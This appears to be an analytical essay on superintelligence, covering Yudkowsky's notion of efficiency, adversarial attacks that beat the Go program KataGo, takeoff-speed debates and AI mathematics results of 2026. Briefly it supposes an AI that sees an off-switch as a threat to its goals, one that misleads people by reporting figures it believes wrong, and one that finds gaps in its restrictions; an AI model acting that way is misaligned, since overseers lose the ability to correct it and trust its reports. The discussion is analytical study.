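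### Plans that no human could improve

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if no human can think of a policy that would serve the agent's own goals better. If $\pi_0$ is the agent's policy and $U$ measures how well an outcome satisfies its preferences, then for any policy $\pi_1$ that a human can think of,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \leq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0]$$

Both policies have to use actions available in the same domain, so nobody can fault a chess engine for failing to bribe its opponent.

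Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Someone predicts that it will follow a plan that yields a million paperclips, and a listener thinks of another plan that seems to yield two million. If the AI is efficient, the listener should reject the prediction. She shouldn't predict that the AI will use her plan either, since there may be an even better one that neither of them has thought of. If the AI does follow the first plan, she should conclude that hers had a hidden flaw or that the first was better than it looked.

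Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing such an AI as a time machine that looks ahead to the result of every possible output and gives the one that leads to the most paperclips. The metaphor is meant to discourage people from imagining that they could persuade the AI to change course, for example by explaining how productive humans are, because the time machine selects outputs only by the number of paperclips that result. It exaggerates the AI's power, since a time machine could find a long encryption key instantly and a real system could not.

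The same article contrasts a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. Someone watching the 1985 engine might notice that it moved its queen too often. An ordinary player without a computer's help can find no such habit in the 2015 engine, and should assume that any strange move it makes is good. The 2015 engine is therefore efficient relative to that player, though it may not be relative to a grandmaster with hours to think.

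Because the definition refers to the agent's own goals, a plan that is terrible for people is not a mistake if it serves those goals. But any behaviour is perfect for some goal. For example, a chess engine that loses every game is efficient if its goal is to lose. So someone has to specify the agent's goals before looking at its behaviour.

Chess engines probably fall short of efficiency relative to the best human players. Arbital's scale puts chess at about that level in 2016, but Arbital's article on efficiency says that people still don't immediately dismiss the idea that a human has found a better move than the engine. Both can be true, because a grandmaster who could overrule the engine would probably do more harm than good over a whole game but might still be right in a particular position.

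In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues studied positions of this kind, which people can usually solve but most engines misjudge. They explain that a program like AlphaZero, which learns through self-play, settles on one good way of playing and may play badly in positions that didn't come up in training. They trained a team of AlphaZero players, rewarding them for playing differently from one another. The team solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero, including some of the hardest, and was about 50 rating points stronger in normal play, enough to score roughly 57 per cent against it. They also say that puzzles that defeat engines are becoming rarer.

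People can also find errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for contradictions between a model's answers and found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. If an engine gives White an 80 per cent chance of winning in one position and a 20 per cent chance in an equivalent one, at least one estimate is wrong. Nobody who sees both estimates can adopt both, so the engine fails the stricter condition for epistemic efficiency, even if nobody knows which estimate to correct.

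### Corporations

According to the educational website AISafety.info, large corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, though some people say they show that superintelligence already exists. Corporations resemble what Bostrom calls "collective superintelligence", but he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a corporation's advantage over individuals depends on whether people can divide up the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player, who would probably have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a large crowd of opponents who chose their moves together.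 Companies also think no faster than their employees, because adding people doesn't speed up anyone's thoughts.

Corporations lack both kinds of efficiency. When a company dismisses a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long known was a mistake, its share price often rises immediately. The investors could adjust what they paid for the shares, but they could not profit by correcting the mistake, so it continued. A company may therefore be inefficient even when its share price is efficient. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and Yudkowsky suspects that the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

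Investors judge the change to be an improvement before they can see its results, so the rise in the share price partly answers the objection that critics of a company are only wise after the event. It's harder to say what a company's goal is. Yudkowsky suggests future cash flow, with later years counting for less, and says his conclusion would be the same for any reasonable choice. But a chief executive who protects his own job at the company's expense may be pursuing his own goals competently. The company's apparent mistake may then be the result of an internal conflict of interest, which a single AI system need not have.

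### KataGo

Corporations fail the test, but they are not far above human level at strategy. The Go program KataGo is a harder case because in 2022 it was far stronger than any human, and the strongest Go program available to the public. It learned mostly by playing against itself. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it.

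In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its likely replies. Its first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained again.

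The new adversary exploited a much deeper weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a clearly superhuman setting, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary, which played badly except against programs with this weakness. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

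One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used similar attacks to beat several other leading programs.

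KataGo therefore fails both parts of the definition. A person who recognises the ring knows that KataGo's estimate of its chances is much too high, and can see that it should defend the ring instead of playing elsewhere. Yudkowsky's scale allows for a program like this, which is strongly superhuman but not efficient.

The weakness had gone unnoticed for years, although many amateurs and professionals used KataGo to practise and to analyse their games. Nobody in 2021 knew about the ring, but people could have found it by training an adversary, as they later did. Whether KataGo was efficient then depends on whether the mistakes a human "could" predict include those that people had the means to discover but hadn't yet. Either way, a long record without known errors is weak evidence of efficiency, because ordinary opponents don't search for the positions in which a program fails.

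The weakness was also hard to remove. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games began from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new versions, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against one of them, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

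- **More practice against rings.** KataGo's developer had kept adding such positions to its training. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024, which searched about 65,000 positions a move. Another found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a better adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42 per cent of games against it. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the defended program, won 81 per cent of games when that program searched only 512 positions a move. When it searched 4,096, the adversary won only 4 per cent.
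- **A different kind of neural network.** They trained a Go program of professional strength on another design, in case the old one had caused the problem. An adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games.

The defences made the attacks take more compute, and defending against any one fixed attack took little. None of them made a program "human robust", which Tseng and colleagues define as making no game-losing blunder that a human would avoid, a standard close to efficiency within Go. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only its own style of play is unlikely to explore strategies it would never use. If so, a system that learns from more varied opponents might not have the weakness. Their results still show that a program can be far better than people on average, and can practise on many examples of one kind of mistake, without learning a general rule that amateurs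 pick up easily.

### Whether a superintelligence must be efficient

A comment under Arbital's article on efficiency offers a short proof that any superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased. If it knew that it had a bias, it would correct it.
2. Predicting the remaining errors in its own predictions is a task, and a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at every task.

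Suppose that humans could predict an error in a superintelligence's estimates. The superintelligence could predict the error too, by the second premise, and would already have corrected it, by the first. So its estimates can't contain an error that humans could predict. The argument covers only estimates, but one could extend it to plans by treating "this plan will work better than that one" as an estimate.

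The second premise depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Under Bostrom's looser definition, predicting its own mistakes could be one of the system's few weaknesses. Even if the system is better than people at this task overall, it may not be better in every instance. KataGo, for example, is far better than people at judging who is winning a game of Go, except when there is a ring of stones on the board. The proof therefore has to assume that the superintelligence foresees every error of its own that any human could foresee, which is almost what the proof is meant to show.

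No agent could meet the standard on some questions. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely it is that its answer to this question will be below 50 per cent. If it answers 40 per cent, the true probability is 100 per cent, and if it answers 60 per cent, the true probability is zero. Anyone who knows which answer the agent will give can predict the direction of its error. A definition can avoid this narrow exception by excluding questions whose answers depend on the agent's own estimate.

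The first premise is plausible for an ideal reasoner, but an agent can know about a bias without being able to correct it. Many people know that they underestimate how long their work will take, yet continue to do so. KataGo was trained on many examples of its error, and adversaries still found new versions of it. Correcting a bias also takes time and computing power, so an agent that cares only about paperclips might sensibly leave a small bias in its estimates of the hydrogen in distant stars. An agent that wanted to mislead people might also report figures it believed to be wrong, in which case people could predict errors in its statements but not in its beliefs.

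The proof shows that an efficient agent must recognise its own errors at least as reliably as people can, in every case, and be able to act on what it finds. High average performance doesn't guarantee either ability. Anyone who says that a future system will be efficient therefore has to give a separate reason, or make efficiency part of the definition of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky's first claim does.

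### Whether efficiency matters

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, questioned the importance of the idea in a comment on the same article. He took epistemic efficiency to mean roughly "smarter in every way" than people, and said he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on it. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in *some* ways. He wrote that efficiency would be enough for many interesting things, but that almost none require it. In his view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way.

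Christiano therefore thought it didn't matter that corporations aren't efficient. People who compare AI with corporations are usually making a point about powerful systems whose goals differ from society's, and that point holds even if the systems make predictable mistakes. He thought that people reason better about AI if they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human, though he considered neither picture very good. He added that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem *easier*, presumably because such a system would at least not misunderstand what people want in ways they could foresee.

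Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible in a system with enough cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. The concept also distinguishes superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to consider equally worrying. It provides a short answer to anyone who says a powerful AI will do one thing when a human can easily think of another that would serve its goals better. He conceded that efficiency is often a much stronger assumption than an argument needs.

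Given that concession, Christiano seems logically right that an AI can find a particular dangerous strategy without being able to find every strategy a human could. For example, an AI needs only modest foresight to see that an off-switch threatens its goals. Arbital's scale supports his point, since on that scale the high-human level is a slightly weaker substitute for efficiency when predicting whether an AI will notice something.

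Yudkowsky also overstated his case when he wrote in his reply that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't even play superhuman chess. KataGo is superhuman at Go without being efficient, and his own scale allows for programs that are strongly superhuman but not efficient.

The concept of efficiency is still useful for judging safety plans that depend on an AI missing something. If engineers expect a system to overlook a gap in its restrictions that they can see, they are assuming that it isn't efficient in that domain. KataGo shows that even a very strong system can make predictable mistakes, but that people may need a great deal of computing power and many trial games to find them.

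Christiano allowed that efficiency marks a fundamental threshold on only one measure: how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. In centaur chess, a human partner can contribute only while the program makes mistakes that the partner can recognise.

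## How much room there is above human performance

A program that gains nothing from human advice may still be only slightly better than people. A system can be strongly superhuman in a domain only if results far better than the best human ones are possible there and a feasible amount of search or learning can find them.

### Rich, exhausted and intractable domains

Let $P(c)$ be the best result anyone can reach in a domain with effort $c$, counting knowledge and computing power as well as time. Let $c_h$ be the most effort that people have put in so far. Domains then fall into three classes:

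- In an exhausted domain, nothing better than $P(c_h)$ exists. Noughts and crosses is exhausted, because people can work through the whole game.
- In an intractable domain, better results exist, but $P(c)$ stays at $P(c_h)$ for every effort that a real system could afford.
- In a rich domain, $P(c)$ rises above $P(c_h)$ at an effort that a real system could afford. Chess is rich, since engines play far better than any grandmaster.

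Arbital compares an intractable domain to a perfectly flat valley with a peak that no feasible search can reach. Guessing a random 128-bit encryption key is one such problem, if the cipher has no flaw. A key with one wrong digit fails as completely as a key with every digit wrong, so a failed guess gives no hint about where to look next. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A superintelligence could hardly do better by guessing, though it might trick the key's owner into revealing it.

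As that exception suggests, a domain can change class when more actions count. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines "logical chess", a universe that contains only the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics. In real chess, a player can also bribe the opponent or rearrange the pieces while nobody is looking. He calls only real chess rich. Under the definition in *rich domain*, people cannot search out all the best strategies, and the known rules give them no easy way to prove that some outcome is impossible. Logical chess has plenty of room for better play, but it fails the second condition.

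Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that few real problems are closed, because most things in the world are entangled with many others. But entanglement doesn't always give control. The article gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls on the Moon, but so slightly that presumably no AI could use the effect. The article also counts a domain as rich if more computing power brings even a small improvement, so a rich domain can still leave no room for a large lead.

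### Speed, copies and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. To explain quality, Bostrom compares humans with other animals, such as chimpanzees, a million of which would not prove a theorem even with unlimited time.

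According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. They can take in several books in seconds, think faster, hold far more in memory, and move to better hardware. People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and the copies can share experience directly, even by averaging their parameter adjustments. Most of these advantages favour speed or collective superintelligence.

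Fast communication may also have a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that humans form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that exchanges data quickly may not need such abstractions and so may never form them. Training on human text seems to supply some of them, but it is unclear whether it supplies enough.

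A worked example shows how much speed and copying could achieve. Suppose an AI system thinks 50 times as fast as a human researcher, and a company runs 100,000 copies of it. A researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can run for all 8,760. In one calendar year, each copy therefore does

$$\frac{50 \times 8{,}760}{2{,}000} = 219$$

working years of thinking, and all the copies together do about 22 million.

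The benefit depends on the job. If the job takes a million working years and can be divided perfectly, the copies finish in about 17 days. If it takes 100 working years and each step depends on the one before, extra copies don't help, and a single copy needs five and a half months. If a project takes people 100 years, including 20 years of waiting for experiments, the AI system cuts the 80 years of thinking to about four months but still has to wait 20 years, so it is only about five times as fast as people.

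Gains of this size already occur in work that needs no experiments. OpenAI produced a 166-page proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and translated it into a form a computer could check. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that the translation, which took OpenAI 17 hours, would have taken people 132,800 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook. Even if the total is ten times too high, OpenAI's system was still almost 800 times as fast as one person.

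Whether speed and numbers can replace quality depends partly on whether anyone can recognise a good answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is one in a million, then a million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If $p$ is one in a trillion, that chance falls to about one in a million. Someone also has to pick out the success from the failures. A computer can do that with formal proofs, but nobody can quickly tell which of a million business strategies is best.

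Better judgement can help more than a huge amount of extra labour. A planner that considers ten options at each step and can examine $10^{20}$ sequences of steps looks 20 steps ahead. Multiplying its labour by 22 million lets it look about seven steps further. If it instead learned to discard all but two options at each step, it could look 66 steps ahead with no extra labour. Genewein and colleagues likewise observe that brute-force search fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

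Still, doing more thinking can lead to better thinking. KataGo developed its judgement by playing against itself, which worked because every game ended with a clear result. A large group of fast AI researchers could also try to design a smarter system, which is why Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two.

### Whether only the equipment is better

Some critics say "superintelligence" is a misleading word for intelligence with better equipment. They argue that speed, memory and copying improve the same kinds of thinking humans already do, much as a crane lifts more than a person but is still lifting. They add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so no machine could have ideas permanently beyond people.

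Most of this is compatible with the definitions of superintelligence, which depend on how well a system performs and don't require a new kind of thought. If better equipment is enough to outperform every human by a large margin, then an intelligence with that equipment is a superintelligence. But the critics are right that fast hardware alone doesn't show that machines will think thoughts no human could follow.

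People might be able to follow a piece of reasoning given enough time, but still be unable to check it before they had to act. For example, a patient person with pencil and paper could carry out a chess engine's calculations and play its moves, but would die before finishing the game. The person also might not understand why the moves were good.

### Limits on any intelligence

Some physical limits leave enormous room above human performance. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A computer operating at this limit on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could erase about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. The connections in a brain pass perhaps $10^{14}$ or $10^{15}$ signals a second, which is millions of times fewer, though the comparison is crude because signals and erased bits are different things.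 The speed of light, which limits how fast any signal can travel, is about three million times the speed of the fastest nerve signals.

The time that experiments take imposes a much closer limit. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes that long no matter who designs it, and parts of AI research have similar delays. A more intelligent system could choose more informative experiments, run more of them at once, and replace some with simulations. It would still have to wait for the rest, and then for people or machines to build what it designed.

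Chaotic systems such as the weather also limit people and machines at similar levels, because small errors in measurement grow quickly. If errors double every $d$ days, then measurements that are $k$ times as accurate extend a useful forecast by

$$\Delta t = d \log_2 k$$

days. With a doubling time of two days, halving the initial error gains two days, and making it a thousand times smaller gains only 20. The real atmosphere is less generous, since the smallest disturbances grow fastest. Intelligence can make better use of the measurements, but it can't recover information that no instrument recorded.

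Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, sets limits that are tighter for some problems than for others. If the only way to solve a puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no choices is to try all $2^n$ combinations, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. On such puzzles a superintelligence would be barely ahead of people with ordinary computers. But Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do far better in practice. Many of the limits also rest on unproven conjectures.

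Incomputability is the firmest limit and perhaps the least restrictive. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A similar result shows that AIXI, the theoretical ideal agent, can't be computed. But people can't answer every such question either, and a machine can still answer many that people have not.

Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from these limits which particular feats are possible. For example, the limits don't tell us whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

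### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, if the proofs held up. He added that the AI had solved less than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

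Later that month, AI systems overturned a supposed limit on computation. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, grows essentially as

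$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for any fixed $c > 0$ it falls below $cn$ once $n is large enough. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, using 14 million output tokens (short pieces of text).

This result is a reason to distrust limits inferred from human failure. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which Bill Gasarch drafted about two years before publishing it, discusses why people believed several similar conjectures. One reason was that many researchers had looked for faster methods and found none, which Gasarch said was worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". P versus NP, the best-known question about such limits, remains open.

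The refutation doesn't help solve actual puzzles, however. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods people already use. So far, AI has shown that there was a lot of room to improve theorems about 3-SAT, but it hasn't found a way to solve 3-SAT faster in practice.

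The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, says that all the important zeros of a particular function lie on one line, which tightly constrains how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a failed attempt to prove it, though the model did improve a longstanding result about the minimum share of these zeros that must lie on the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

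The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows that number theory had room above what people had achieved, but it doesn't show how far Claude alone exceeds them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and worked out where to apply them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone.

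Alpöge's proof also tests the claim that people can follow anything given enough time. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it leaves thirteen steps as unproved assumptions. However, a shortened Lean proof followed within five days, and Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler. People may well come to understand it, and until then they can rely on the result because a machine can check it.

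Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, shows how quickly a rich domain can be exhausted. The number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ tables grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and researchers try to lower $\omega$. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind got it below 2.37117 in August and OpenAI got it to 2.25 in October. Doubling $n$ now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations. Within that model, not even a superintelligence could lower the exponent further. It might still find methods that run faster on tables of practical size, since the exponent only describes how the number of steps grows.

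These are famous successes, so they may exaggerate how much room is left in a typical problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a broader test, in which mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36, and fell short in 8. In the 36 ties, people may have already found the best possible answer, or both they and AlphaEvolve may have missed a better one. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, which suggests that AlphaEvolve's advantage is more in speed and breadth than in quality.

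Failures are also weak evidence of a ceiling. Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but by November it had helped to find a proof.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, and progress doesn't depend on experiments or better instruments. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of room for improvement in fields such as weather forecasting, where forecasters depend on their instruments and have to wait to learn whether they were right. Researchers can test how much room is left in forecasting by giving later models the same measurements as earlier ones. If the forecasts improve, the earlier models had not reached the limit of what those measurements allow, but if forecasts improve only with new instruments, the earlier models had probably reached that limit.

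## Whether uneven abilities leave a threshold to cross

The AI systems that settled famous mathematical problems in 2026 still make elementary mistakes in other areas. Their abilities are often called "jagged" because they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. If abilities keep arriving at different times, AI might pass humans in one domain after another without any single moment when everything changes.

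Some people still expect a threshold. They argue that generality would let a system do new kinds of things, because a system that can learn any domain can also combine domains in a single plan. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a cautious version of this view from Yudkowsky, who says the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He compares crossing it to adding the last gear to a machine, which then becomes far more powerful.

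On the continuum view, ability rises smoothly and no single point matters much. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since present models already are, and they suggest that society may go through a series of large changes instead of one. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues for smoothness on the grounds that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI first, because it is easier to build. He also argues that a system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast.

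*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the disagreement to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would develop as gradually as agriculture and industry did. "Slow takeoff", a common name for the continuum view, is misleading. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on the same blog, explains that the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point, because capable systems appear well before the final breakthrough.

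Continuous progress can also be very fast. Tom Davidson, whose forecast that post reviews, asks how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to being able to do all of them. If it takes a few months, most people will experience the change as a jump.

Yudkowsky's efficiency standard creates a threshold by definition, because a system either makes some mistakes that people could predict or makes none. The two sides disagree about whether anything else changes once a system makes no such mistakes.

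### The chimpanzee argument

The best-known argument for a threshold compares humans with their nearest relatives. It has four premises:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are biologically close. They share about 95 per cent of their DNA, their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and a human brain is about three times as large.
2. Humans can learn a vast range of things that chimpanzees can't, including many, such as calculus and rocket design, that evolution never selected for.
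3. A fairly small change in the design of a mind therefore produced a very large gain in generality.
4. AI development will reach a similar point, at which a small addition brings a similar gain.

If all four are true, AI will at some stage become much more capable very quickly.

Yudkowsky supports the third premise by arguing that tasks which look different often need the same mental work. For example, captaining a ship and forging a sword both require building plans from smaller steps and correcting one's movements along the way. A species that gets better at this shared work gets better at many tasks at once. The argument has limits, since programs became superhuman at Go without becoming general, but it explains why humans outperform chimpanzees at almost every intellectual task.

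A common objection is that culture and language explain most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Nobody raised alone would invent calculus, because people build on what earlier generations learned, and language lets them pass it on with few errors. An individual human may then be only moderately cleverer than a chimpanzee, and the great difference is that human knowledge accumulates. Richard Ngo takes a similar view in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general cognitive and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching.

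Culture probably isn't the whole explanation, because some individual scientists have achieved far more than others with much the same education. Nor does it remove the threshold, since culture may itself take off suddenly. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $q$. The skill then passes, on average, through a chain of about

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

learners before someone gets it wrong. At 90 per cent accuracy the chain has about 10 links, at 95 per cent it has 20, and at 99 per cent it has 100. A species whose memory and attention improve gradually could therefore find that culture becomes much more useful over a short period. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland that support this idea. A commenter replied that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to teach than others, such as building a house. Each skill might cross its own threshold at a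 different time, and the total number of skills that a species can pass on would then rise smoothly.

Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee argument challenges the fourth premise. He argues that chimpanzees are of little use as engineers because they were never selected for engineering. Evolution selected for reproduction, and a chimpanzee that taught its neighbours slightly better would hardly have had more offspring, because most of the benefit went to the neighbours. Evolution therefore did not select for culture until it was easy to reach, and progress then looked sudden. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they should find weak versions of general reasoning early and improve them step by step.

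One commenter gave the example of a physics student who starts abstract algebra late but learns it quickly. Tests of the student's algebra alone would show a sudden jump, even though the underlying mathematical ability had been growing for years.

Ngo was 50 per cent confident that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. He was only 30 per cent confident that developers will continually pursue every simple change that makes AI much more capable, because they may spend years looking in the wrong direction while hardware accumulates, then suddenly find the missing piece. If the two claims are independent, Christiano's answer has a 15 per cent chance of fully succeeding. A commenter asked why Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a jump. Ngo replied that the more detailed the argument gets, the less sure he is that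 it is about the right thing.

That caution seems right, because the argument generalises from a single case and its conclusion depends on what evolution would have done under different conditions, which nobody can observe. Language models also fit the analogy badly, because they learn from human text and so begin with the culture that humans took thousands of generations to build. If culture was what mattered, AI may have made the jump when it learned language, or it may do so later, when systems can permanently keep what they learn from their own experience and pass it on.

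### The last task that needs a person

A better argument for a jump starts from the fact that the slowest part of a job can hold back the whole job. It assumes that AI improves smoothly, and it doesn't rely on a comparison with chimpanzees.

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 95 per cent of the work 100 times as fast. The automated part now takes just under a day, but people still need five days for the rest. The project takes about six days, so it runs about 17 times as fast as before. In general, if AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, then

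$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It has much the same form as the formula for copying skills. In both formulas, when little remains, a small further reduction makes a large difference to the result.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
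| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

If the automated share rises by one percentage point a month, the project goes from 17 times to 100 times its original speed in the final five months, and more than half of that gain comes in the last month. The final step is larger with a faster AI, and one that works 1,000 times as fast speeds the project up elevenfold by taking over the last 1 per cent. To an outsider, the AI would seem to have crossed a threshold, although its abilities grew at a steady rate.

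In practice, people reorganise work around a bottleneck long before the last task is automated, which the calculation leaves out. In the example, AI could check everything twice and prepare summaries, so that people need two days at the end instead of five. Even if this doubled the AI's work, that work would take under two days. The project would then take about four days and run 26 times as fast, and full automation would later speed it up fourfold instead of sixfold. A company might also redesign its product so that it no longer needs the human step, or accept slightly worse results without it.

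Genewein and colleagues add that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. That pressure could spread the gains over time, because effort goes to the worst bottleneck first, or it could cause the last few tasks to be automated in quick succession. Companies also need time to use what AI can already do. Davidson counts a job as one that AI "can automate" if the AI is in theory clever enough to do it, even if a company would still have to adapt the system to that job.

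A late jump can occur only if the final task is one that people cannot shrink or avoid but that a better AI can take over all at once. Waiting for clinical trial results is not such a task. Choosing which research problems to pursue might be, since a bad choice wastes all the work that follows and a more capable system could perhaps learn to choose as well as people do. The bottleneck argument therefore allows for a jump in some kinds of work, but it gives no reason to expect one across the whole economy at the same time.

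### The ability profile of late 2026

Current AI is already very strong at some tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The model scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out tasks by typing commands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

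These percentages don't measure how far a model is from human ability, because a score also depends on how hard the test is. A model that fails almost half of a very difficult test may still do better than most people would.

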